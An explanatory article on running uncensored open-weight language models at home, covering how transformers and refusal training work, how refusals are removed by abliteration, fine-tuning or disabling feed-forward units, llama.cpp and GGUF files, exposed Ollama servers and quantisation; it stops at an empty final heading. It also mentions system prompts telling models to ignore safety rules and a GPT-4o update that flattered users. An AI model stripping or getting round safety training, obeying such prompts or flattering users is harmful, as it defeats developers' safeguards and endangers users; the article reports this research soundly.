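# Running uncensored open-weight language models locally: software, context limits, hardware and the removal of refusals

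## What open weights, local inference and uncensored models are

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. Inference means running a trained model to produce text, and local inference means doing so on one's own computer instead of sending the text to a company's servers. Some of the models that people run this way are what users call "uncensored", meaning that they seldom refuse requests, usually because somebody has edited or retrained them.

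The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards unless someone alters them. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27.8 billion of them, and at 16 bits (two bytes) each they take up 55.6 GB. A weight file groups these numbers into matrices, and small companion files record the model's dimensions and vocabulary. A separate program, the runtime, has to load the weights and do the arithmetic. A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same matrices as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so there is no separate list of forbidden subjects that a user could delete.

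### From text to the next token

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, including padding.

The model first looks up each token of the text in a table and replaces it with a vector, which in Qwen3.8-27B is a list of 5,120 numbers. The vector then passes through 64 layers. Each layer computes two things and adds both to the vector:

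$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{FFN}(x)$$

This running sum $x$ is the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so an early layer's contribution stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

Attention moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the model computes three smaller ones: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of the current token $t$ with the keys of all tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

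$$\mathrm{output}_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v_s, \qquad a_{ts}=\frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{r\le t} e^{\,q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In the unfinished sentence "Maria lent Tom her bicycle because his had a", attention lets the last position draw on "bicycle", making "puncture" more probable than "leak". Qwen3.8-27B runs this full comparison in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, a variant that uses fewer resources by keeping a fixed-size running summary instead of every earlier key and value.

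The second term, FFN, stands for feed-forward network. It processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. With the usual three matrices of 5,120 by 17,408 in every layer, it has about 17 billion of the 27.8 billion.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The runtime picks a token from this distribution, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces refusals in the same way. Tokens such as "I" and "can't" get high probabilities at the start of the reply, and once they are picked, they make the rest of the refusal likely.

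### Prefill, decode and mixture-of-experts models

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, since all its tokens are already known. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. The runtime saves the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Prefill does a lot of arithmetic for each pass through the weights, whereas decode needs another pass for every token it adds.

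Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so every token passes through essentially all of its language weights. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The larger model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters, of which about 5.1 billion are active for any one token. Each of its 36 layers contains 128 separate feed-forward networks, called experts. A small matrix called the router scores all 128 from the token's residual stream. The four experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over those four scores. Because the next token may go to four other experts, a computer running the model needs room for all 116.8 billion parameters, even though it uses fewer than one in twenty of them for each token.

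### Where refusals come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "How do I descale a kettle?", it may answer, or it may produce more questions about kettles, as a web page might.

Turning this into a chat model takes further training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the usual three steps in order, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, with the same next-token objective as before. Preference optimisation uses two responses to a prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Reinforcement learning has the model write responses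 and rewards those that pass a check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

At this stage, developers teach the model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful queries paired with refusals, as Xue, Qi and colleagues describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). According to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), two safety data sets supply about 60,000 examples for Olmo 3's supervised stage and some 14,000 more for preference optimisation. Harmful queries also contain harmless phrases, and Xue and colleagues argue that the model learns to refuse in response to these too, which would explain why chat models sometimes refuse innocent questions.

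The Allen Institute released checkpoints from each stage of training, so outsiders can measure the effect of each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at these stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to decline. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate to 3.0%, preference optimisation raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it partly back down, leaving the finished chat model at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% for the base model to 9.8% for the finished one.

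The base model's 39.0% also means that in most cases it gave no unsafe answer. Some of those replies may just have gone off topic, but some base models do refuse harmful requests. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, put harmful queries to three pretrained-only models and found that Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. (One plausible reason is that web text now includes many chatbot transcripts.) They then searched each model for a small set of units in the feed-forward networks responsible for the refusals. Switching off fewer than 1% of the units ended nearly all refusals, and on another benchmark the share of harmful requests that the models complied with rose from 33–48% to roughly 90%. Separate searches on the same model found sets that overlapped by only 26%, so this is better evidence that base models have some ability to refuse than that the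 ability is located in one place. Later training seems to make this weak and inconsistent tendency dependable.

All this training changes the chat model's weights, and its refusals come from those weights rather than from a second program that inspects its text.

### Hosted services and downloaded copies

A hosted service, which people use through a company's website or programming interface, can also run such a second program to screen prompts before the model receives them and replies before the user does. The provider can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, learned from outside testing that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the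 previous one.

None of this applies to a downloaded copy. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to run it, and Casper and colleagues call switching it off trivial. There is no account to close and no central log of what people ask. The developer also cannot take the model back. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and the company cannot reach those copies. OpenAI acknowledged this at release, writing that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals and that it could not then revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes open-weight releases as irreversible, but notes that the same openness helps research and innovation.

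Models with open weights are not always run locally. Alibaba also offers its Qwen models as a hosted service, and anyone can run a downloaded model on a rented server. The important distinction is between people who control the weights and people who only send text to the model. For people who control the weights, the main remaining safeguards are the model's trained tendency to refuse and any gaps in its knowledge that the developer created by filtering the training data. OpenAI, for example, filtered material on hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss. Removing a model's refusals does not supply the missing knowledge.

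### Three kinds of uncensored model

Edited models are made by abliteration, which removes refusals by changing a chat model's weights directly, without ordinary training. Most versions remove a "refusal direction" from the residual stream. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes the method as needing only a single graphics processor.

Fine-tuned models become uncensored through further training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between training on ordinary conversations with every refusal removed and training on harmful material itself. Training on harmful material can give a model new abilities as well as make it more willing to comply.

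Base models are the third kind of uncensored model, since nobody trained them to refuse. Lin and colleagues include GPT-J, one of the earliest on their list, and Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had almost 20 million downloads. The label "uncensored" fits base models only loosely. Mistral-7B-v0.1 refused 16% of harmful queries in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and a base model's answers can be erratic for reasons unrelated to safety.

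People also merge models by averaging the weights of an uncensored model with those of another, and the merged model tends to behave like a mix of the two. Models made in any of these ways may be called "uncensored" and still refuse some requests. When Lin and colleagues gave harmful prompts to 84 models they classed as uncensored, the models answered 69% without refusing, compared with 23% for a comparison group of 22 ordinary models.

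Some people want uncensored models because ordinary ones refuse harmless questions, or often refuse requests related to their work or hobbies, such as security testing, medical questions or erotic fiction. Others object on principle to a company deciding which questions software on their own computer will answer, and some want help with crime.

The number of such models depends on what one counts. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" (the name of a program that automates abliteration). Lin and colleagues had counted 11,598 a year earlier, but about three quarters of those were compressed copies of other uncensored models. Only 1,620 came from training or fine-tuning and 548 from abliteration.

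10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is probably the best guide to the number of distinct models because it separates originals from copies. It counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. An AI model sorted them and no human checked its accuracy, so the figures are approximate, but the upward trend is harder to doubt. Uploaders produced about 89 originals a month before Heretic appeared in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. If that pace held, the total would have reached roughly 4,800 by July 2026. Models with three to eight billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, were the largest group, at 41% of all originals and copies counted.

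## How llama.cpp and similar programs run a model

A downloaded model, uncensored or not, needs a separate program, called a runtime, to run it. On a personal computer this is usually llama.cpp, a free program written in C and C++, or another program that contains it. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, calls llama.cpp the de facto standard because Ollama, LM Studio and almost every other local tool rely on it.

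The programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023, shortly after the weights of Meta's LLaMA models became available. Meta's own code for running them required PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). Gerganov wanted to run LLaMA on a MacBook using only 4 bits per weight, and wrote in the original project notes, "I have no idea if it works correctly" (quoted in Willison, 2026). About a day later, Willison was running the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a laptop from a file of about 4 GB.

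### What a GGUF file contains

Alibaba and other developers usually publish a model as a folder of weight files and smaller companion files. llama.cpp needs all of this in a single GGUF file, so someone has to convert the model first. The format dates from August 2023, and its parts always come in the same order. The weights are stored as tensors, which are arrays of numbers, usually matrices.

| Part of the file | What it contains |
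|---|---|
| Header (24 bytes) | The letters "GGUF", the version of the format (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata | Named settings, such as the architecture, the number of layers, the longest context, the vocabulary and the chat template |
| Tensor list | The name, dimensions and number format of each tensor, and its position in the last part of the file |
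| Tensor data | The weights themselves, which make up nearly all of the file |

In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, one entry in the tensor list would describe a 5,120 by 17,408 feed-forward matrix in the first layer. At 16 bits per number, llama.cpp would read 178 MB of weights from the position given in that entry. The number format can differ between tensors, which is useful for quantisation.

The project's earlier format stored the settings as a fixed sequence of unnamed values, so adding a setting for a new kind of model could make older files unreadable. GGUF gives every setting a name, and a program can skip any settings it doesn't need.

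Abliteration changes numbers in the tensor data but not the tensors' dimensions. An abliterated copy of Qwen3.8-27B therefore runs in the same programs as the original, uses the same amount of memory and generates text at the same speed.

### From a question to a reply

Suppose someone has a GGUF copy of Qwen3.8-27B and types "How do I descale a kettle?" into a chat window.

llama.cpp has already read the header, metadata and tensor list, and has usually memory-mapped the weights. This means that it asked the operating system to treat the file on disk as if it were already in memory. The operating system then reads each piece of the file when the program first uses it, and keeps it in spare memory afterwards. A model can therefore seem to load at once, take a while over its first reply and start faster the next time. If the file is larger than the available memory, the operating system has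 to keep discarding pieces and reading them again. Decode suffers badly from this because each new token needs nearly all the weights. Reading 55.6 GB from a drive that delivers 5 GB a second takes about 11 seconds, and that pays for a single token. On a computer with a separate GPU, llama.cpp copies weights into the GPU's own memory, and it can leave some layers in main memory if they do not all fit.

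A chat template then puts the question into a form that the model can process as a user's message. The template is a short program, normally written in a templating language called Jinja, that turns a list of messages into one string. It puts a marker before and after each message to show who wrote it, and adds any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). It ends the string with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the most probable continuation is an answer.

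Next, the tokeniser splits the string into tokens. Byte-pair encoding, the common method, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, following a ranked list of joins in the GGUF file. Each marker in the template has its own token, and the tokeniser must recognise the marker as a unit.

ggml, a library that Gerganov began in September 2022, does the arithmetic. For each model architecture, llama.cpp has code that lists the operations in every layer and their order. ggml sends those operations to a back-end suited to the hardware: CUDA for Nvidia GPUs, Metal for Apple's, HIP for AMD's, Vulkan for many makes, or ordinary CPU code. During prefill, the program reads the prompt in large batches. In April 2026, Willison ran a Qwen model with llama.cpp. It read a 20-token prompt in 0.4 seconds and wrote 4,444 tokens in 2 minutes 53 seconds, or about 26 tokens a second. The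 prompt was too short to show how much faster prefill usually is than writing.

The part of llama.cpp that picks each new token is the sampler. Its main setting is the temperature $T$, which divides the model's scores $z_i$ before the softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and 2%, so the output becomes more predictable. Other samplers remove candidates altogether. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 90% and a temperature of 1, it would keep the first two tokens here. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who also wrote the abliteration program Heretic, devised two more samplers that llama.cpp includes. DRY penalises tokens that would repeat an earlier passage word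 for word, and XTC sometimes removes the most likely tokens to make prose less predictable. Because sampling is usually random, a model can refuse a request and then answer it on the next attempt.

The reply ends when the sampler picks the token that closes the assistant's turn, or when it reaches a length limit.

The chat window is often a separate program that sends messages to llama.cpp's local server. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's programming interface, so software written for OpenAI's models can often use a local model once the server address is changed. The chat program normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. The server compares the conversation with the contents of the KV cache and only has to process the new part.

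### Ollama, LM Studio and other runtimes

Ollama and LM Studio make llama.cpp easier to use. Ollama, written in Go, downloads models by name and runs a server in the background. LM Studio is a desktop application where people search for models, download them and chat with them in the same window. MLX, ExLlama and vLLM use their own code for the arithmetic rather than llama.cpp's.

| Program | Built on | Hardware it suits | Users |
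|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | C/C++ and ggml | Almost any CPU or GPU, including Macs | One or a few |
| Ollama | Go, with llama.cpp and ggml | Much the same as llama.cpp | One or a few |
| LM Studio | The Electron framework, with llama.cpp, and also MLX on Macs | Desktop and laptop computers | Mostly one |
| MLX | Apple's own library for array arithmetic | Macs with Apple's chips | Mostly one |
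| ExLlama | PyTorch and its own CUDA code | Nvidia gaming GPUs with room for the whole model | One or a few |
| vLLM | PyTorch and its own GPU code | Servers with data-centre GPUs | Many |

The CPU and GPU in these Macs share one pool of memory, so MLX does not need to copy the weights between them. ExLlama supports fewer kinds of hardware than llama.cpp in exchange for speed on Nvidia cards.

vLLM differs most from the others. When a GPU writes only one reply, most of its capacity for arithmetic stands idle during decode. vLLM uses the same pass through the weights to write the next token of many replies at once. New requests can join the batch after any token, without waiting for the current replies to finish. It also divides the KV cache into small blocks and hands them out as replies grow, so it doesn't have to reserve the maximum length for everyone. llama.cpp can handle several requests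 in parallel too, but for a company with hundreds of users vLLM is the more natural choice. For one person with a laptop, these features bring little benefit.

### The move to Hugging Face and Nvidia's planned purchase

llama.cpp reached version 1.1.0 on 26 November 2026. Its core developers have worked for Hugging Face since February, when Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) announced that Gerganov and the ggml team were joining. Hugging Face already maintained Transformers, the library in which developers usually publish the reference code for a new model. According to the parts of the announcement that Willison quotes, the two teams want to make conversion from Transformers to ggml nearly automatic and to make local models easier for casual users to install.

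In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the main website for sharing open-weight models and employ the team behind llama.cpp, the main program for running them at home, including on AMD's and Apple's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every model builder and not to require its own hardware. According to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI and a way to harm its rivals. On 4 December the sale was still pending and was expected to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). If Nvidia neglected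 rival hardware, llama.cpp's licence would allow others to continue from the existing code, though they would have to find people to do the work.

### Common failures

Local models often perform worse than they should, for reasons unrelated to their weights. In March 2026 Gerganov blamed most of these problems on prompt construction, chat templates and the harness, which is the program around a model that assembles its prompts and carries out its actions, and some on inference bugs. Different groups develop these components, and Gerganov warned, in remarks that Willison reproduced, that what users observe is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way". Gerganov was discussing coding agents, which depend on long prompts and exact formatting, so these problems probably affect ordinary chat less. Gerganov still used Qwen3.6-27B for coding almost daily that spring, with a minimal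 harness and a short system prompt.

A wrong chat template is sometimes obvious. The model may finish its answer and then write the user's next question, because the runtime stops only at a different closing marker. The reply may also contain fragments of markers, or a tool call written as ordinary text. Milder template errors only make the answers somewhat worse, which is harder to notice. Ollama has long had its own template language, so someone had to translate each developer's Jinja template and could make mistakes. A wrong template may also change how often a model refuses, since the model learned to refuse in conversations that used the right markers.

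A model may support 128,000 tokens or more, but the runtime reserves memory for a context window whose default size can be far smaller. Ollama's default was 2,048 tokens until 2025, when its developers raised it to 4,096. Newer versions choose a larger default on computers with more GPU memory. Some runtimes, including recent versions of llama.cpp's server, return an error when a prompt is too long. Others cut the prompt to fit and record this only in a log, if at all. If a user pastes a contract of 12,000 tokens into a window of 4,096 and the runtime keeps only the end, about two thirds of the contract is lost. The model may then wrongly answer that the contract has no notice period, because the clause was on page two. In a long chat, early messages can be lost in the same way, so the model seems to forget them. Users can detect missing text by comparing the number of prompt tokens that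 the runtime reports with the length of what they sent.

New architectures take time to support because someone has to write the list of operations for each one. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, an earlier model with the same Gated DeltaNet layers as Qwen3.8-27B, in September 2025, but llama.cpp did not support it until late November, and the first working version was slow. If llama.cpp has no code for an architecture, it stops with a clear error. Partial support is more confusing. The model may run but be unable to read images, or it may run very slowly because one operation has no GPU version yet and runs on the CPU instead. A small mistake in the arithmetic can produce fluent text that gets worse as the conversation grows. The most reliable way to check for such mistakes is to run the same prompt through llama.cpp and the developer's reference code and compare the probabilities of the next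 token.

Uncensored models go through even more steps before they reach the user. One person may edit the weights, another may convert and compress them, and a third may package the result for Ollama. If such a model rambles or ignores instructions, the removal of its refusals may have damaged it, but a bad conversion or the wrong template could equally be the cause. Comparing it with the original model is fair only if both have been converted, compressed and packaged in the same way.

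### Does local mean private?

Privacy is one of the main reasons for running a model at home. The model's developer does not receive the prompts if the model really runs on the user's computer. But Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the models in Ollama's list with "cloud" in their tag run on Ollama's own servers, so anything a user types to them leaves the machine.

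Prompts can also remain on the computer's disk, where a thief, an employer or the police may find them. Murtuza tested this with versions of Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp from August 2025, on both Windows and Linux. A script gave every program the same ten prompts, some with unusual keywords that were easy to search for. Murtuza then shut the machines down normally and searched copies of their disks.

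LM Studio left the most data behind. Its chat files contained all ten prompts and all the replies, with times and the name of the model. Ollama's history file contained all ten prompts typed at its command line, but no replies and nothing sent by other programs. With llama.cpp, the operating system's command history recorded prompts included in the command that launched the program, but not prompts typed into a running session. Those prompts were in the computer's working memory while the program ran.

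LM Studio can also keep text extracted from documents a user has shared with a model, even after the user deletes the originals. It stores conversations so that people can return to them, and Murtuza's ranking mostly reflects how convenient each program is. Ten prompts on clean test machines are enough to show where traces end up, though newer versions may behave differently. Murtuza also assumed that the disks were not encrypted. If a computer has full disk encryption and is switched off, nobody can read these files without the password.

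A local server that can be reached from the internet is a more serious exposure. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but its interface requires no login, and changing one setting opens it to everyone. People can also expose the server by accident. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's own example for Docker, a common way of packaging server software, makes the server reachable from other machines, and that a popular Linux firewall does not block those connections.

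SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer are open at any one time. About 36% turned up only once, and a core of some 23,000 produced most of the observations. The security company Rapid7 looked at 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026, Cornelißen reports. Comparing this single scan with a 293-day total cannot show whether the number is falling. Exposure of AI software in general seems to be growing. Underhill's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) reports that Censys measured a rise of that size in nine months. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that only 2% of the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in a Mysterium VPN study had a login at the level of the web connection.

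Strangers find these servers. Rapid7 saw signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers in its scan (55%), mostly unfamiliar entries in the list of models, some of which had been there since June. The true share could be higher, because intruders can delete such entries. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October. The first malicious request came within five hours, and 426,832 requests of all kinds followed in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to write something. Roughly three quarters of the requests only gathered information about a server, such as which models it had.

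Strangers who find an open Ollama server mainly get free use of the owner's hardware and electricity. They can't retrieve old conversations through its interface, which has no function for that. Private data is at risk from flaws in the software and from whatever else the owner has connected. Cornelißen describes a flaw in Ollama versions before 0.17.1 that exposed contents of the server's memory, where Murtuza found prompts during use. Rapid7 found entries aimed at password files and similar secrets on 55 servers, but no proof that the attackers obtained them. About 28% of the open servers also had embedding models, which people use to search collections of documents, and Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers have access to internal company files.

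SentinelLABS found that 48% of the servers in its survey advertised models that can call tools, meaning other software that runs code or fetches data. At least 201 used ready-made "uncensored" system prompts that instruct the model to ignore its safety rules. That count covers only prompts visible from outside and omits models with edited weights, which need no such prompt. Many of the servers were on home internet connections. If a stranger uses one of them to write phishing messages, the owner pays for the electricity, and any outside connection the server makes appears to come from the owner's home.

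## How quantisation shrinks the weights

At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up 55.6 GB, more memory than most home computers have. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces small errors. It also speeds up decode, because the computer has less data to read for every token. Most people who run a model of this size at home use a quantised copy, often one that a stranger made.

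### Rounding a block of weights

llama.cpp's simplest 4-bit format, Q4_0, divides each matrix into blocks of 32 weights and stores one scale $s$ per block. Four bits can represent 16 values, in this case the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The program divides each weight $w_i$ by the scale and stores the nearest whole number $q_i$. At run time it multiplies by the scale again to get an approximate weight $\hat w_i$:

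$$q_i=\mathrm{round}(w_i/s), \qquad \hat w_i = s\,q_i$$

Take a block of only eight weights. The largest in size is −0.080, and a scale of 0.010 turns it into −8.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.012 | −0.031 | 0.006 | 0.044 | −0.080 | 0.027 | −0.008 | 0.033 |
| Divided by the scale | 1.2 | −3.1 | 0.6 | 4.4 | −8.0 | 2.7 | −0.8 | 3.3 |
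| Stored number | 1 | −3 | 1 | 4 | −8 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Restored weight | 0.010 | −0.030 | 0.010 | 0.040 | −0.080 | 0.030 | −0.010 | 0.030 |

Quantisation changes each weight in this example by at most 0.004. But if the fifth weight were −0.80, the scale would have to be 0.10, and the other seven weights would round to zero. Small blocks limit this error because an outlier affects only the weights that share its scale.

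A related format, Q4_1, also stores an offset $m$ for each block and restores weights as $\hat w_i = s\,q_i + m$, with $q_i$ running from 0 to 15. This suits blocks whose weights are not centred on zero. In both formats, one more bit roughly halves the gap between neighbouring values. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) shows that this cuts the variance of the rounding error by a factor of about four.

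### Bits per weight and file size

The scale takes up space too. In the example, eight 4-bit numbers and a 16-bit scale make 48 bits, or 6 bits per weight. A real Q4_0 block spreads its scale over 32 weights, so it uses 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_1 uses 5 because it also stores an offset.

Many files also use more than one format. Q4_K_M, a popular choice, stores most matrices at 4.5 bits per weight and some of the more sensitive ones at about 6.6. Kurt's Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.1-8B was 69.4% smaller than the 16-bit original, an average of 4.9 bits per weight.

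The memory that the weights need follows from

$$\text{bytes}=\frac{\text{parameters}\times\text{bits per weight}}{8}$$

For the 27.8 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-27B, this gives:

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB |
| 8 | 27.8 GB |
| 4.9 (typical of Q4_K_M) | 17.0 GB |
| 4.5 | 15.6 GB |
| 3 | 10.4 GB |

The software company Quesma lists a Q4_K_M file of this model at 17 GB, as the formula predicts. The 8-bit file is 29 GB rather than 27.8 GB, mainly because of the scales. The KV cache needs additional memory, though runtimes can quantise it too.

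### llama.cpp's families of formats

The older fixed formats are Q4_0, Q4_1, Q5_0, Q5_1 and Q8_0. The first digit is the number of bits, and the second is 0 if a block has only a scale or 1 if it also has an offset.

K-quants, such as Q4_K, group weights into super-blocks of 256. In Q4_K, each super-block has eight sub-blocks of 32 weights, each with its own scale and offset. Q4_K also quantises the scales and offsets, to 6 bits each, and stores two 16-bit numbers per super-block for restoring them. The overhead is (8 × 12 + 32)/256 = 0.5 bits per weight, the same as in Q4_0, which has scales but no offsets.

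K-quants also choose the scale more carefully. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, set out the algorithm, which until then had existed only as source code. It looks for the scale and offset that minimise a weighted error,

$$\sum_i u_i\,\bigl(w_i-(s\,q_i+m)\bigr)^2$$

where $u_i$ is the importance of weight $i$, which usually depends on its size. The program tries slightly different scales, rounds the weights with each, calculates the best $s$ and $m$ for the rounded values and keeps the combination with the smallest error. The endings S, M and L in names such as Q3_K_M show how many of the model's matrices get more bits than the nominal number.

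An importance matrix replaces that guess with a measurement. Someone runs the original model on sample text and records how large the inputs to each column of weights tend to be. Errors in weights that multiply large inputs do more damage, so the quantiser prioritises reducing them. The resulting file is no larger and works in the same programs. The uploader bartowski used an importance matrix for the files shared as *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*.

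I-quants are mainly for very low bit counts, where rounding each weight separately works badly. Most store one code for each group of weights, and the code points to an entry in a fixed table of patterns. In IQ2_XXS, for example, 8 bits select one of 256 patterns of sizes for eight weights, and 7 more bits record seven of their signs, from which the eighth is worked out. Including scales, this comes to about 2.1 bits per weight. I-quants depend heavily on a good importance matrix, and looking up the patterns can make them slow on a CPU.

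The 4-bit floating-point formats space their values unevenly, with smaller gaps near zero, where most weights lie. In MXFP4, each weight is stored as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, uses blocks of 16 weights and needs 4.5 bits per weight. OpenAI included the rounding in the later stages of training gpt-oss and published the model with its expert weights in MXFP4. Converting a finished model to MXFP4 without such training tends to reduce accuracy more.

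Other runtimes, such as vLLM, often use files made with GPTQ or AWQ, which both rely on sample text. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the ones not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors. AWQ rescales the most important weights before rounding so that they lose less precision.

### How much quality is lost

Kurt used llama.cpp to make 13 quantised copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and ran the same tests on each. The table shows some of the results. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The average also includes tests of common sense, instruction-following and truthfulness. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The bits per weight were calculated from Kurt's file sizes.

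| Format | Bits per weight | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of five tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16 | 77.6 | 63.5 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 77.5 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 7.35 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 | 78.5 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 77.4 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 75.7 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 7.74 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.2 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
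| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 8.96 |

Benchmark scores barely change down to Q4_K_M. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a difference of a point or so may be chance, and the 5-bit copy's small lead over the original probably means nothing. The loss becomes steep at about 4 bits per weight. Q3_K_S is less than half a bit per weight smaller than Q3_K_M but scores five points lower on GSM8K. Below that, quality falls quickly. Egashira, Staab and colleagues retrained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama for security experiments, and the Q2_K copies, which need about 3.2 bits per weight in practice, scored roughly 13 points lower on MMLU than the same models at full precision.

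Small newer models can be more sensitive to quantisation. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured the probability each quantised copy assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, released in 2025, an 8-bit copy gave each token a probability about 0.2% lower on average than the original did. The loss was about 13% for a plain 4-bit copy at 4.5 bits per weight and about 20% for an MXFP4 copy. For the older Llama-3.2-3B, the loss at 4.5 bits was only about 4%. This measure favours the original, since a copy can word a good answer differently, and Kaya did not benchmark the models' abilities.

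Larger models seem to survive stronger compression. Quesma tested four quantised files of Qwen3.8-27B, from 29 GB down to 6.2 GB, which is about 1.8 bits per weight. The smallest performed around the level of random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and longer reasoning made it worse. Unsloth, which makes these files, reports that the 6.2 GB version has the same most likely next token as the original about 72% of the time. The differences add up over an answer of several hundred tokens. Unsloth also reports that a nominally 2-bit version of about 10 GB, or about 3 bits per weight, wrote a working web page with one small bug, though a single web page is weak evidence.

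Two files with the same label can also differ, because uploaders use different sample texts and give extra bits to different matrices. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 files of a single model from seven uploaders and ranked them by KL divergence, which measures how much a copy's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. Q4_K_M or a 5-bit format is a sensible starting point for most people with enough memory.

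### Does quantisation change how often a model refuses?

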